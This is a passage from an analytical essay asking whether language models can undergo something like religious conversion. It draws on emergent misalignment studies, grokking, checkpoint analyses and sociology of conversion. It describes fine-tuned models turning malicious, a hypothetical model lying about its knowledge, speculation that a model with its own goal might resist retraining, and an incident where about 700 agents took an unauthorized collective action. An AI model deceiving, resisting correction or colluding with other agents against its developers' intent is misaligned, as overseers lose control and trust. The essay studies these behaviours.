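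On the operating-system view, the network has no aims of its own. It computes what a character would say, much as a simulation computes where a ball would land, and any goals belong to the character. If that is right, replacing a careful Assistant with a malicious one would change the only goals there are. The shoggoth view, named after a fictional alien creature, is at the other extreme. On this view, the network itself has aims, perhaps very strange ones, and plays the Assistant because doing so serves them. A change of character might then leave those aims as they were.

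The router view lies between these. Suppose a company trains a model to keep users talking. The network might learn to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. None of the characters would want to hold the user's attention, but the system as a whole would act as if it wanted to.

Marks and colleagues give two main reasons to expect agency to lie mostly in the Assistant. First, post-training may teach a network little and mainly draw out what it learned in pre-training, though they say the extent of this is poorly understood. Second, adapting a character the network can already model is a simple way to fit the post-training data, which consists almost entirely of conversations that a human-like character could plausibly have. But networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human examples, so their skill at pursuing a win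 can't have come from a character in a text. Marks and colleagues expect much heavier post-training to leave more room for agency that doesn't come from a character.

When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as though the request were part of a data file. This is some evidence against the shoggoth view, since a network with strong aims of its own might show them when the formatting is missing, but the observations so far don't settle whether that view is right.

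Another experiment is harder to interpret. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message in which a coin flip would decide which of two tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 would do: a probability problem, which the model tends to prefer, or a plan for poisoning a city's water, which it tends to avoid. The text stopped just before the result of the flip. The model continued it with the result that selected the probability problem 88 percent of the time and the other result 1 percent of the time. In many variants of the test, the pre-trained version usually gave the two results about equal probability.

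The Assistant wasn't speaking at that point, so the change affected more than the Assistant's own dialogue. The network itself may have acquired preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the network wrote, in which case the preferences would still be the Assistant's.

To separate these explanations, researchers could look for an aim that stays the same when the character changes. If a fine-tuned network worked towards one result while playing a nurse, a pirate and a tax inspector, and in text with no Assistant, the aim would probably belong to the network, whereas an aim that vanished with the character would support the operating-system view. Costa and Vicente's study of 100 personas comes closest to this design. The answers changed across those personas, but they moved towards both ends of the scale and became less repeatable, which looks more like damage than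 a shared purpose.

Inspecting activations could help distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour. In another of Marks and colleagues' examples, a developer trains a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might produce a character who knows the results and lies about them. Or it might switch, for that question only, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who answers honestly. The replies would be identical, but features linked to deception should be active only if the character is lying. If the network has switched characters instead, the misleading policy would be the switching itself.

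A conversion also requires the same individual to exist before and after the change. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which individual, if any, would have a language model's beliefs and desires. They defend the view that it would be the "virtual instance", the model as it runs in a single conversation, and argue that two persona-based views are also serious candidates.

If the individual is a virtual instance, fine-tuning doesn't convert any individual, because conversations that start afterwards contain different ones. Identifying the individual with the model doesn't obviously solve this, because Beckmann and Butlin define a model by its architecture and weights, and fine-tuning changes the weights. A machine convert seems to require a persona that persists through a change of weights, as Paul remained the same person through his conversion.

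### How a model differs from a convert

The toxic persona feature appears to have formed during pre-training, and fine-tuning made it more active. Wang and colleagues also caused emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning. They argue that a score for each answer could hardly specify a new character in detail, so the training probably drew on something already in the model. Overall, training seems to have selected a character the model could already produce.

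Human converts also start with existing beliefs, such as the belief that only one religion can be true. But the Dutch converts had to fit more churchgoing and prayer into their ordinary weeks before they called themselves Christians. GPT-4o could already write a villain's lines before anyone trained it on bad advice, so the training only had to make it play a villain by default.

The kinds of change also differ. Converts' basic traits hardly change, though some of their broad values do. In models, the best-measured changes are in traits such as malice and sarcasm, and there is little evidence about goals. If a person became sarcastic and cruel overnight without taking up a new cause, most people would suspect illness or drunkenness before conversion.

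The sharpest difference is how easily the change reverses. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples, misalignment had fallen to 0.1 percent, which amounted to one ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5 percent in the same number of steps. They write in the abstract that restoring alignment takes "just a few hundred benign samples".

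People who leave a religion usually do so over years, whereas training a model on health advice nearly removed its misaligned character, even though the advice wasn't aimed at that character. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody can adjust a believer's brain directly. Still, new converts don't usually lose their faith by taking an unrelated course, such as first aid.

But the reversal was incomplete. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on as many as 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the prompt resembled the original coding task, it still gave them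 0.41 percent of the time. A model that had not been fine-tuned never did.

That is a very low rate, but it shows that a model can pass the usual tests and still keep a trace of the old training. The trace resembles Kokotajlo's if-else compromise more than a convert's commitment, because the model behaves well in most contexts and occasionally behaves badly in one. At least in these experiments, emergent misalignment tends to leave a network with more context-bound habits, whereas the worry about consolidation was that training would merge such habits into one goal.

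## Are a network's sudden changes sudden in the same way?

The surveys of converts were months or years apart, so they could not show whether anyone's goals changed overnight. Researchers can test a network far more often, and they have repeatedly seen a measured quantity change sharply over a short stretch of training. They call this a phase transition, by analogy with water, which stays liquid as it cools until it freezes at a particular temperature. The case they understand best involves arithmetic.

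### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in the missing entries in tables of arithmetic. One table held the results of division modulo 97, which uses the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and wraps round to 0 after 96, much as the hours on a clock wrap round after 12. They trained the network on half of the table. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the symbols gave no indication that 5 comes after 4.

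Within 1,000 gradient steps, the network was right on nearly all of the half of the table it trained on. On the other half, it showed very little sign of doing better than chance until about step 100,000. Then its accuracy on that half began to rise, and it was almost perfect close to step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues called this pattern grokking. The network first memorized its training half and only much later generalized to questions it had never seen.

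The rise looks sudden on the graph partly because the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so steps 100,000 to 1,000,000 take up the same width as steps 100 to 1,000. Most of the network's training steps took place during the rise.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a network of this kind on addition modulo 113, showing it 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. It memorized those examples quickly and generalized after about 10,000 passes through the data. The researchers then worked out how it did the addition from its weights and activations.

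The network treats numbers as angles. Imagine a dial with 113 marks. To add 100 and 50, turn the pointer 100 marks and then another 50. It passes 0 and stops at 37, which is the answer. The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, and combines two angles with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the numbers to be added, and w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, which sets how far the pointer moves for each mark. For every possible answer c, the network then calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. On a single dial some wrong answers score almost as well, so the network adds up the scores from five dials with different values of k, and only the correct answer scores well on all five. The network's performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five dials from its calculations,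 and improved slightly when they removed everything else.

Once the researchers knew the method, they could measure how much of it was already present at earlier checkpoints. They tested how well each checkpoint did using only the dials, and how much worse it did on its training sums without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized sums without using the dials. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied on them more and more, even for sums it had already memorized, but it still did poorly on new sums. Its results on new sums then improved suddenly between passes 9,400 and 14,000.

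The cause appears to be weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The dial method needs smaller weights than a memorized table does. Once the dial method could solve the sums on its own, weight decay gradually removed the memorized answers, and they stopped interfering with the network's answers to new sums. Nanda and colleagues therefore deny that grokking is a sudden shift.

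This is only partly reassuring for anyone worried that a model's goals might consolidate between two tests. A network can change steadily for a long time while its test results stay flat, and internal measurements can sometimes reveal the change. But Nanda and colleagues built their measures from the finished network, after much manual work, and could not predict when the test results would jump. Someone watching for a new goal would have to recognize it before it had fully formed, without a finished example for comparison.

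Later researchers learned to control grokking. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between two circuits, groups of weights that each do a particular job. One circuit memorizes and the other generalizes, and weight decay favours whichever is more efficient. The team predicted two further effects from this account and confirmed both. In ungrokking, a network that has generalized returns to memorizing. In semi-grokking, the late improvement is only partial.

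Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, traced grokking to the overall size of the weights. They produced it in networks that learned from images, language and molecules, where it doesn't normally appear, and eliminated it in networks that learned arithmetic. Power and colleagues had already seen the delay between memorizing and generalizing shrink when they trained networks on more of the table. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression, the standard method for fitting a line to data. A long delay followed by a sharp improvement can therefore occur without a neural network or anything like a mind. Since researchers can lengthen or remove the delay by changing their settings, grokking is weak evidence that networks generally change abruptly.

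### When the measurement makes the jump

A second kind of sudden change appears when researchers compare models of different sizes. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jump often comes from how researchers score the models.

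Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets credit only if every step succeeds. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p²⁰.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Average number of failed steps | Chance that all 20 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | about 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | about 12% |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | about 67% |

The model improves steadily, from four failed steps to two to fewer than one. But someone who looked only at the last column would see it go from hardly ever completing the task to usually completing it.

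Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on arithmetic problems with the GPT-3 family of models. Larger models seemed to acquire the ability abruptly when an answer counted only if every digit was right, but performance improved smoothly with size when the researchers scored the same answers by the number of wrong digits. By asking enough questions, they also found that small models that had appeared to score zero were slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, two all-or-nothing scoring methods accounted for more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities.

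The choice of score doesn't explain every jump. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a network can't solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, however it is scored. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also concludes that some discontinuities remain under smoother scores. But the layer requirement can't explain a jump during training, because a network normally has the same number of layers throughout.

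In Nanda and colleagues' experiment on grokking, the sudden improvement also showed in the test loss, a continuous measure of how much probability the network gives to the right answers. So grokking isn't purely an effect of how answers are scored. The researchers had to look inside the network to find something that changed more smoothly.

The arithmetic of p²⁰ also applies to a single model tested at successive checkpoints. Many studies of character score each answer as either misaligned or acceptable, so a steady worsening of tone could look like a jump once most answers crossed the line. The panel studies of religion have the same problem because they identify conversion by a changed answer about affiliation. A man whose attachment to a church grew evenly over three years would appear to convert on the day he changed his answer.

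A jump of this kind can still matter. A model that completes a dangerous 20-step task two times in three is a much greater threat than one that completes it once in a hundred, even if it improved smoothly. But the jump doesn't show that something inside the model suddenly reorganized.

### Does character change in a jump?

The strongest claim of a sudden change in character comes from Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They studied the broad bad behaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning, and made the training as simple as they could. They froze the model's weights and trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The smallest possible adapter can push the model's activations along only one direction, more strongly for some inputs than for others, so training it consists largely of finding that direction and how strongly to push.

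Turner and colleagues report that this direction turned sharply during a short stretch of training. This was the mechanistic phase transition, and it corresponded to a behavioural one, a sharp change in how misaligned the model's answers could become. The turn was measured in the adapter itself, so scoring answers yes or no can't have created it. But ordinary training might have spread the change across many weights, and an adapter with a single direction may have forced it into one visible turn.

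In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for the onset of misalignment in 12 openly available models. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, saving checkpoints during training. Each model completed 240 sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model wrote that it would end the friendship after training on secure code, but described hunting the person down with a gun after training on insecure code. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 10, and the gap between the two versions' scores was the measure of misalignment.

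In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, the gap stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then widened sharply. By step 8 the model had learned 93 percent of what it would learn about writing insecure code. The average across the seven runs that produced misalignment was also 93 percent. This order fits the comparison Betley's group had made between emergent misalignment and grokking, since the model first learns the narrow task and then goes beyond it.

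Schreiber and Goldstein say that misalignment appears late in training, but this was not true of every run. The last checkpoint without detectable misalignment came at step 24 or later in four of the seven runs, and at step 8 or 12 in the other three, where misalignment was late only relative to the task. They also dated the onset by statistical significance, which can make a gradual change look delayed. A small decline doesn't count until it stands out from the noise, so some of the models may already have been getting worse at checkpoints that passed.

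The delay also depended on the subject of the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, on average after only 39 percent of the training. The models couldn't learn most of the task without also becoming misaligned. Many of the test questions concerned safety and harm, so the medical training was much closer to what the test measured.

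Other checkpoint studies show different parts of a model's character changing at different times. *Emergent Misalignment*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, at every checkpoint of its fine-tuning. On medical data, hallucination (stating made-up things as fact) spiked early, and malicious behaviour followed 18 to 22 checkpoints later. On mathematical data, hallucination rose but malicious behaviour never appeared. The abstract describes misalignment as evolving gradually, with warning signs. If training had switched the model from one complete character to another, the two traits should have changed at about the same time.

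Zhang and colleagues compared misalignment with training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the answers in its fine-tuning data. In most cases, misalignment grew steadily as the loss fell, with each halving of the loss adding roughly the same amount. This doesn't rule out a sudden rise in misalignment during training, because the loss itself sometimes fell very quickly and then levelled off. In those runs, misalignment could have risen just as quickly.

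Zhang and colleagues also tried to get better behaviour from the same model by varying the learning schedule, which sets how large each training step is. They raised and lowered the step size in several patterns, but the runs ended up much alike. On the larger sets of questions, when one run had learned the bad financial advice better than another, its score for good behaviour was never more than about five points out of 100 higher. They acknowledge that their schedules may not have differed enough to produce a different result.

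Even when a model's output changes sharply, most of the change may have little to do with its character. Schreiber and Goldstein report that Arnold and Lörch, in *Decomposing behavioral phase transitions in emergent misalignment* (2025), attributed only about 3 percent of the total change in behaviour to alignment. Changes in style and persona peaked earlier, and alignment deteriorated last. Someone who measured only how much the model's text had changed would mostly have measured style. Someone might similarly misjudge how much a convert's character had changed by counting the convert's new words and the new pictures in the house.

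The parallel with grokking is still the best support for the worry about consolidation. In Nanda and colleagues' network, a general rule displaced thousands of memorized answers because it needed smaller weights. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues (2026) which suggests that training reaches general misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one subject. If training favors one broad disposition over a collection of narrow ones, perhaps it could also favor one goal over a collection of habits, and the goal could displace the habits once it was complete.

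But addition modulo 113 has a single rule that fits every example exactly. In post-training, the right response may be honesty in one example, brevity in another and refusal in a third. It is far from clear that any single goal would reproduce all of these responses more efficiently than separate habits do. The checkpoint studies did not find such a goal, but they were not designed to look for one.

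### Sudden insight in people and in small networks

Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024), in *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks*, compared people and networks directly. They showed 99 people clouds of moving dots and asked them to press one of two keys depending on the direction the dots moved. In the hardest trials, most of the dots moved at random, and people were right only about 60 percent of the time. Partway through, the colour of the dots began to indicate the correct key. Participants weren't told about this change, but anyone who noticed it could ignore the movement.

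About half of them, 49 people, improved abruptly. Löwe and colleagues counted an improvement as abrupt if it was steeper than any in a control group for whom colour never helped. Among the 49, accuracy on the hardest trials rose from 62 percent in the 50 trials before the switch to 83 percent in the 50 after it, and the switch often took only 15 to 30 seconds. It came after a delay that varied widely between people and averaged 130 trials. Most of the 49 later said they had used colour.

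The researchers then gave an equivalent task to 99 very simple networks, and 46 of them switched just as abruptly, after an average delay of 175 trials. The networks learned by ordinary gradient steps, with no special mechanism for insight. Each had one input for movement and one for colour, and multiplied each input by two adjustable numbers, a weight and a gate. Training also pushed the gates towards zero unless they were useful.

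While colour was still irrelevant, its gate stayed near zero, so its weight had no effect on the answers, but small random disturbances during training could still make that weight grow. When colour became useful, the weight averaged 1.2 in the networks that later switched and 0.4 in the others. Löwe and colleagues call this "silent knowledge". The name overstates what the networks had learned, because colour had been random until then and the weight had grown by chance.

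Because the gate and the weight are multiplied together, each gradient step changes the gate in proportion to the weight, and the weight in proportion to the gate. Progress is slow while the gate is tiny. As the gate grows, the weight grows faster, which makes the gate grow faster still, so behaviour changes abruptly even though the learning rule stays the same. When the researchers started a new batch of networks with weights as large as those in the networks that had switched, the share that switched rose from 46 to 71 percent. Without the random disturbances, none switched.

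The experiment shows that an abrupt change in a person's behaviour doesn't require a separate mental process for sudden change, though it doesn't prove that people's brains work this way. The result depended on how training limited the gates, and only 18 percent of somewhat larger networks switched abruptly and after a delay. But it is the closest match here between sudden change in people and in networks, and it weakens the argument that gradient steps are too small to produce anything sudden.

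The match between people and networks concerns insight into a task. Before and after the switch, people were trying to press the correct key, and training was pushing the networks towards correct answers. Both had found a better means to the same end. Conversion in the sense that matters here would be more like starting to pursue a different result, such as pressing the left key as often as possible even when it was wrong.

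Mathematically, this kind of acceleration could in principle occur wherever one learned quantity multiplies another, not only with dots and colours. In a large model, that might include whatever represents an aim. An abrupt change of goals is therefore conceivable for a network, but this doesn't show that training ever produces one.

### Different clocks and different evidence

Gradient steps can't be converted into days. The network that learned to add modulo 113 went through the same few thousand sums about 10,000 times before it generalized, and nothing else happened to it during that time. A person who converts over a year also works, sleeps, quarrels and makes friends, and any of these may contribute to the change. The first 8 of DeepSeek's 40 steps covered roughly 1,000 examples of code, and this fifth of its training doesn't correspond to any particular period in a person's life.

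For safety, the interval between tests is a more useful unit for measuring how sudden a change is. A change that takes five training steps looks gradual if developers test the model at every step, but instantaneous if they test only the finished model. Developers can choose this interval, though testing more often takes more computation. Psychologists studying conversion have much less choice, because people tire of answering questionnaires.

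Researchers can also test an old checkpoint for something nobody had thought of when they saved it, as Nanda and colleagues in effect did with their dials. Nobody can go back and ask the Hong Kong converts an extra question about what they valued three years before. Researchers can also repeat a network's training. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each model twice on the same code with different random settings. Llama-3.1-70B became detectably misaligned in only one run, and Qwen3-235B stayed well behaved until step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other. With only one run of each, they might have attributed a result to the model or the code when it was partly due to chance. Paul's journey to Damascus can't be repeated, so nobody can say how often he would have arrived unchanged.

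The most important difference is whether the change is in a network's skills or its traits. According to Nanda and colleagues, a 2021 study by McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero, a program that teaches itself to play chess, quickly learned many human chess concepts between training steps 10,000 and 30,000. Its skill changed greatly, but its training rewarded winning throughout. Grokking and the switch to colour are also jumps in skill, while emergent misalignment is a change in traits that is sometimes sharp.

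To find a sudden change in a network's goals, researchers would have to test successive checkpoints on long, varied tasks. They would need to see whether one checkpoint began to pursue, in every task, a result that the previous checkpoint did not pursue.

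## Does anything in training do the work of a social group?

Converts usually have friends, relatives and fellow members around them, but GPT-4o had no such group while it was trained on bad advice about cars. If these people help to reorganize a convert's goals, something in training must have the same effect for the comparison with networks to hold.

### Friends first, doctrine later

Lofland and Stark (1965), in *Becoming a World-Saver*, gave the best-known account of how a group draws people in. They studied early American followers of Sun Myung Moon, the Korean founder of the Unification Church. The group expected the world to return to the conditions of the Garden of Eden by 1967. After more than a year of observation from inside the group, Lofland and Stark concluded that a convert had to meet seven conditions:

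1. feel a lasting and acute tension;
2. look to religion to solve problems;
3. think of himself or herself as a religious seeker;
4. meet the group at a turning point in life, such as failing at university or in business;
5. form an emotional bond with at least one member;
6. have no outside ties strong enough to hold him or her back;
7. spend a great deal of time with members.

The first six were enough to make someone profess the faith sincerely, but only the seventh led believers to give the group all their time and money.

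Conversions tended to follow friendships. The missionary who brought the faith to America first won over a housewife. Two of the housewife's neighbours followed, then the husband of one of them, then his workmate. The missionary recalled that when she met the group in Korea she "could not agree with the message intellectually". She enjoyed the members' company, stayed on, and later decided the message was true. Lofland and Stark describe final conversion as coming to accept the opinions of one's friends.

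Close relationships could also work against the group. A newly married student was close to joining, but the meetings embarrassed his wife. One night he arrived in tears and announced that he was leaving, although he still thought the message was probably true. It was months before he stopped believing it entirely.

These conversions took months. The five early converts professed belief for many months before committing fully, which they did after the missionary moved in with two of them and close to two others. Another woman resisted moving into the group's communal house for 11 months. Within two months of moving in, she went from lukewarm belief to complete dedication, and she later went to Germany as a missionary.

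Later studies of larger groups, several of which Everton reviews in *Networks and Religion*, also found that friends mattered. In 1980 Stark and Bainbridge found that people were much more likely to join the Mormon church if they had first made friends with Mormons. *Networks and Religion Ties That Bind* (2014) describes written advice that told Mormons to play down religion while they made friends with outsiders, and to mention their own faith only later. Also in 1980, Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson found that most social movements, religious or not, recruit through friends and family. The one exception they found was the Hare Krishnas, whose members had to cut their outside ties and so had no outside friends left to recruit.

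The pattern extends to radicalization. According to Everton, Marc Sageman found in 2004 that 83 percent of recruits to the global Salafi jihad, a violent Islamist movement, joined through a social tie. Anger at American policy may have enlarged the pool of possible recruits, but generally only people who knew someone in the movement joined.

### How much of this is cause?

Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested the seven conditions on an American Buddhist movement, Nichiren Shoshu. Snow spent a year and a half as a participant, and the two also analysed 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper. They concluded that five of the seven conditions were not necessary for conversion. For example, fewer than a quarter of the converts had looked to religion for answers beforehand, and several said they realised how unhappy they had been only after they started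 chanting.

Snow and Phillips disagreed most sharply with Lofland and Stark about outside ties. Nichiren Shoshu converts didn't have to give up their old friends, and conversion sometimes improved relations with family and roommates. The movement encouraged these ties because every friend was a possible recruit. But Snow and Phillips kept the other two social conditions, arguing that conversion of any kind is very unlikely without a bond to a member and intensive contact with the group.

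Of the 330 testimonies with enough information, 82 percent came from people whom friends or relatives had recruited. Because the figure covers only people who joined, it doesn't show whether having a friend in the movement made joining more likely. Suppose that 1,000 people hear about a movement, 820 from friends and 180 from strangers, and that a tenth of each group joins. Then 82 percent of the converts will have come through friends, even though friendship made no difference to anyone's decision. The figure would also be 82 percent if only 200 had heard from friends and the same 100 people joined, but in that case 41 percent of those with a friend in the movement would have joined, against about 2 percent of the rest.

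For three years, Hui and colleagues followed people who had not yet converted, so they could make the missing comparison between those who later became Christians and those who didn't. At the start, they asked participants how strongly they agreed that their closest friends took part in religious activities. The answers didn't predict who would convert.

This is a difficulty for the social account, though a limited one. The researchers used a single question, with five possible answers, about religious activity in general, so a friend's visits to a Buddhist temple would have counted. It also didn't cover friendships that began during the following three years, when someone might well have met a first Christian friend. The analysis adjusted for beliefs such as that only one religion is true. If friends had influenced those beliefs, the adjustment would have hidden part of the friends' effect.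 Hui and colleagues also warn that, with only 46 converts, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Other critics doubt that friends are always the main route into a movement. In *Social Networks and Conversion*, Lewis (2014) reports that existing ties were not the main way people first made contact with several new religions. He adds that recruitment changes as a movement ages, and that researchers overlooked this because they usually studied a movement at only one point in time.

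Early Mormon history shows such a change. Stark (1998), in *The Basis of Mormon Success*, reports that the church began with six men in April 1830 and had 62 members by September, mostly the founders' relatives and closest friends. Seven years later, missionaries with no congregation in Britain began preaching publicly in the mill town of Preston and baptized several hundred people within months. Stark attributes much of the British success to poverty, resentment of the established churches and hope of a new life in America. The first converts may also have brought in their own friends afterwards.

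Some parts of the social account seem to hold up better than others. In *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, Greil and Rudy (1984) compared ten case studies, including the original one. Bonds with members seemed important in eight. Weak or broken outside ties seemed important in six, mainly in groups that outsiders disapproved of and that required members to give up their jobs and families. Greil and Rudy found intensive contact, or at least intense involvement in the group's aims, in all ten, although their table records no evidence on this point for the Mormon case.

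One of the two cases without bonds was a group organized around UFOs, whose structure and beliefs discouraged close ties. The researchers who studied it didn't think its members had really converted, because the members already held similar ideas. Greil and Rudy make the same complaint about the study of Mormons, which offered no evidence that anyone's outlook had changed. This weakens both exceptions, but many of these studies also treated joining as conversion, so they show how people come to belong to a group more clearly than how their goals change.

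The best comparison in their review comes from a 1980 study by Galanter, which found that people who considered joining the Unification Church but didn't join had more affiliations outside it than those who did. Overall, the evidence makes it likely that other people strongly affect whether someone joins a demanding group and stays in it. It is less clear that other people are necessary for every conversion. A quiet change of religious affiliation in Hong Kong may depend on them less than a move into a commune.

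### What a group does for a recruit

"Social influence" covers several effects, and a training run might reproduce some without the others. The easiest to match is control over what a person hears. Unification Church members gave high priority to moving new believers into the communal houses, where they heard the doctrine every day and hardly anything against it. A developer has far more control during fine-tuning, because the chosen examples are the only text that adjusts the weights. In both cases, earlier learning from childhood or pre-training remains.

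A recruit who keeps a few sceptical friends may be hard to win over completely, and training has a rough parallel. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed a little ordinary conversation into the insecure code used to train GPT-4o, the model behaved well on the standard questions. But it still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the code. The ordinary conversations also never mentioned the code, whereas sceptical friends argue with the doctrine.

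A group also helps its members interpret what they see. Lofland and Stark describe how believers interpreted minor daily events as moves in a war between good and evil spirits, with the convert at its centre. Training can do something similar when the text around an example changes what it implies, as when requests for insecure code said it was for a security class. But the developer supplied that interpretation with the example, while the commune's members applied theirs to whatever happened that day, planned or not.

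A group's approval influences a recruit largely because the recruit already cares about the people who give it. Reinforcement learning differs because training on a grader's score works whether or not anything in the network wants a high score. People often call this score a reward, which makes it seem more like a group's approval than it is, because the word suggests that the network wants it.

Members of a group also remember one another's conduct and talk about it. Everton explains that people in close-knit groups can easily watch each other, and that gossip about someone's weak commitment can damage their reputation. A grader usually scores each answer separately. Even if it penalizes a thousand dishonest answers, the model doesn't gain a reputation for lying that lowers the score of its next honest answer. Developers could build a grader that keeps such a history, but ordinary training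 doesn't use one.

Social pressure can also change behaviour without changing belief. Everton describes a 1979–1980 survey of Black Americans in which 41 percent of those in the rural South went to church a few times a month, compared with 21 percent of those outside the South. The researchers, Ellison and Sherkat, suspected that some of the rural churchgoers didn't much want to attend and went just often enough to protect their standing. A reward could likewise produce good answers without producing the goal the developer intended. So even if training had an exact counterpart to social approval, it wouldn't necessarily reorganize a network's goals.

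Groups make unusual beliefs seem normal. A doctrine that sounds absurd coming from one stranger sounds less absurd when everyone around you takes it for granted. Training can have a similar effect on a language model, because if most documents that answer a question give the same answer, learning to predict them makes that answer more probable. But a sensible person is persuaded more by ten people who reached a view independently than by one person who repeats it ten times, whereas ten copies of a document can push a model's weights repeatedly in the same direction, even though they contain no more evidence than one.

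The closest match is probably imitation. In Nichiren Shoshu, a Junior Group Leader was responsible for each new member, and was usually the person who had recruited them. Snow and Phillips describe this leader as an example of how members talk, think and act. The leader visited new members at home to help them chant correctly and took them out to recruit strangers. Similarly, fine-tuning on example answers directly trains a network to imitate them.

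Vetter and colleagues' results suggest that reading about a bad character affects a model less than seeing a demonstration in the format the model itself uses. If so, the match is closer still, because a new Buddhist could also read about chanting without becoming someone who chants, and the Junior Group Leader's job was to show the recruit what to do. But the leader was often a friend, and the recruit could have refused to copy them, whereas a network in training can't choose whom to imitate.

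Training has no real counterpart to what people lose by leaving a social group. In 1980 Stark and Bainbridge studied a group that expected the imminent end of the world. Everton reports their finding that 14 percent of the leaders' direct relatives left early, compared with 25 percent of those related only to the leaders' relatives and two-thirds of those with no family in the group. Leaving meant giving up a belief, and for members with relatives in the group it would also have meant giving up their families. The figures don't prove that the prospect of this loss kept people in, since the leaders' relatives may also have believed more strongly from the start.

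A fine-tuned model has no social group to lose when developers retrain it. This may partly explain why emergent misalignment was so much easier to reverse than a religious commitment. A model that already had a goal of its own might have a reason to resist retraining, but that can't explain how the goal arose.

### Does the missing attachment matter?

The largest gap between human conversion and training is attachment, the bond that often forms before a recruit accepts the doctrine. Snow and Phillips suggest that such a bond brings a person into contact with the movement's message, makes the message more credible and adds pressure to take it seriously.

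Training doesn't need a social group to get the network's exposure to new material, because the developer decides what the network reads. A missionary has to make friends before anyone will listen for an hour, but a program can show a network 6,000 examples without any such preparation. Credibility has a partial counterpart, since a network can learn that some kinds of document are more accurate than others if this helps it predict text. Social pressure seems to be missing. Nothing in an ordinary training run corresponds to the student's fear of losing his wife, or to the missionary's pleasure in the company of people whose doctrine she didn't yet accept.

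The absence of attachment from training matters little to the comparison if attachment mainly brings people into daily contact with members, and that contact then changes their goals. The case studies give this view some support. Intensive contact appears in more of them than personal bonds do, and the early American converts had friends in the group for months before daily contact turned their belief into commitment. The case of the newly married student is evidence against it, because he had heard the message and thought it was probably true, yet his attachment to his wife decided the outcome.

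Attachment to the group and what a convert would lose by leaving matter more to whether the change lasts. They keep a convert in the group through periods of doubt, and Lofland and Stark report that firm believers stayed close to anyone whose faith was wavering. The machine equivalent would have to protect a new disposition from other training that worked against it. Nothing in the fine-tuning experiments protected it very well.

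In the studies of groups that report timing, people usually took weeks or months to move from interest to commitment, even when they saw members daily. These studies are therefore poor evidence that a system can adopt a governing goal in one abrupt step, no matter how many of a group's functions training can reproduce.

### Models in the company of other models

Developers now build agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps. These agents can exchange messages, which makes them closer to a real group than a dataset or a grader is.

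Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used a naming game to test whether a population of LLM agents could agree on a convention that nobody had chosen for it. In each round, the program paired two agents at random, and each picked a name from a fixed list without seeing the other's choice. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see only a short record of its own recent rounds.

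In groups of 24 agents, and in larger ones of up to 200, a single name came to dominate. A name that has produced a few matches appears as a success in several agents' records, so those agents choose it more often, which produces more matches. Some names won more often than others even when single agents had initially shown no preference for them, so the preference arose from the interaction. When a large enough minority of agents was set to always use a different name, the rest of the population switched to it.

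This reproduces one function of a group quite well, since the agents came to treat an arbitrary choice as the normal one. But every agent had instructions to seek points by matching its partner, and that aim never changed. The agents converged on a means to that aim, much as drivers converge on one side of the road. Adopting such a convention isn't a conversion, even for a driver who moves from France to Britain and has to switch sides.

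METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated an incident in which some 1,200 agents communicated with one another, though their developer had meant to keep them apart (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them joined a single action that nobody had authorized.

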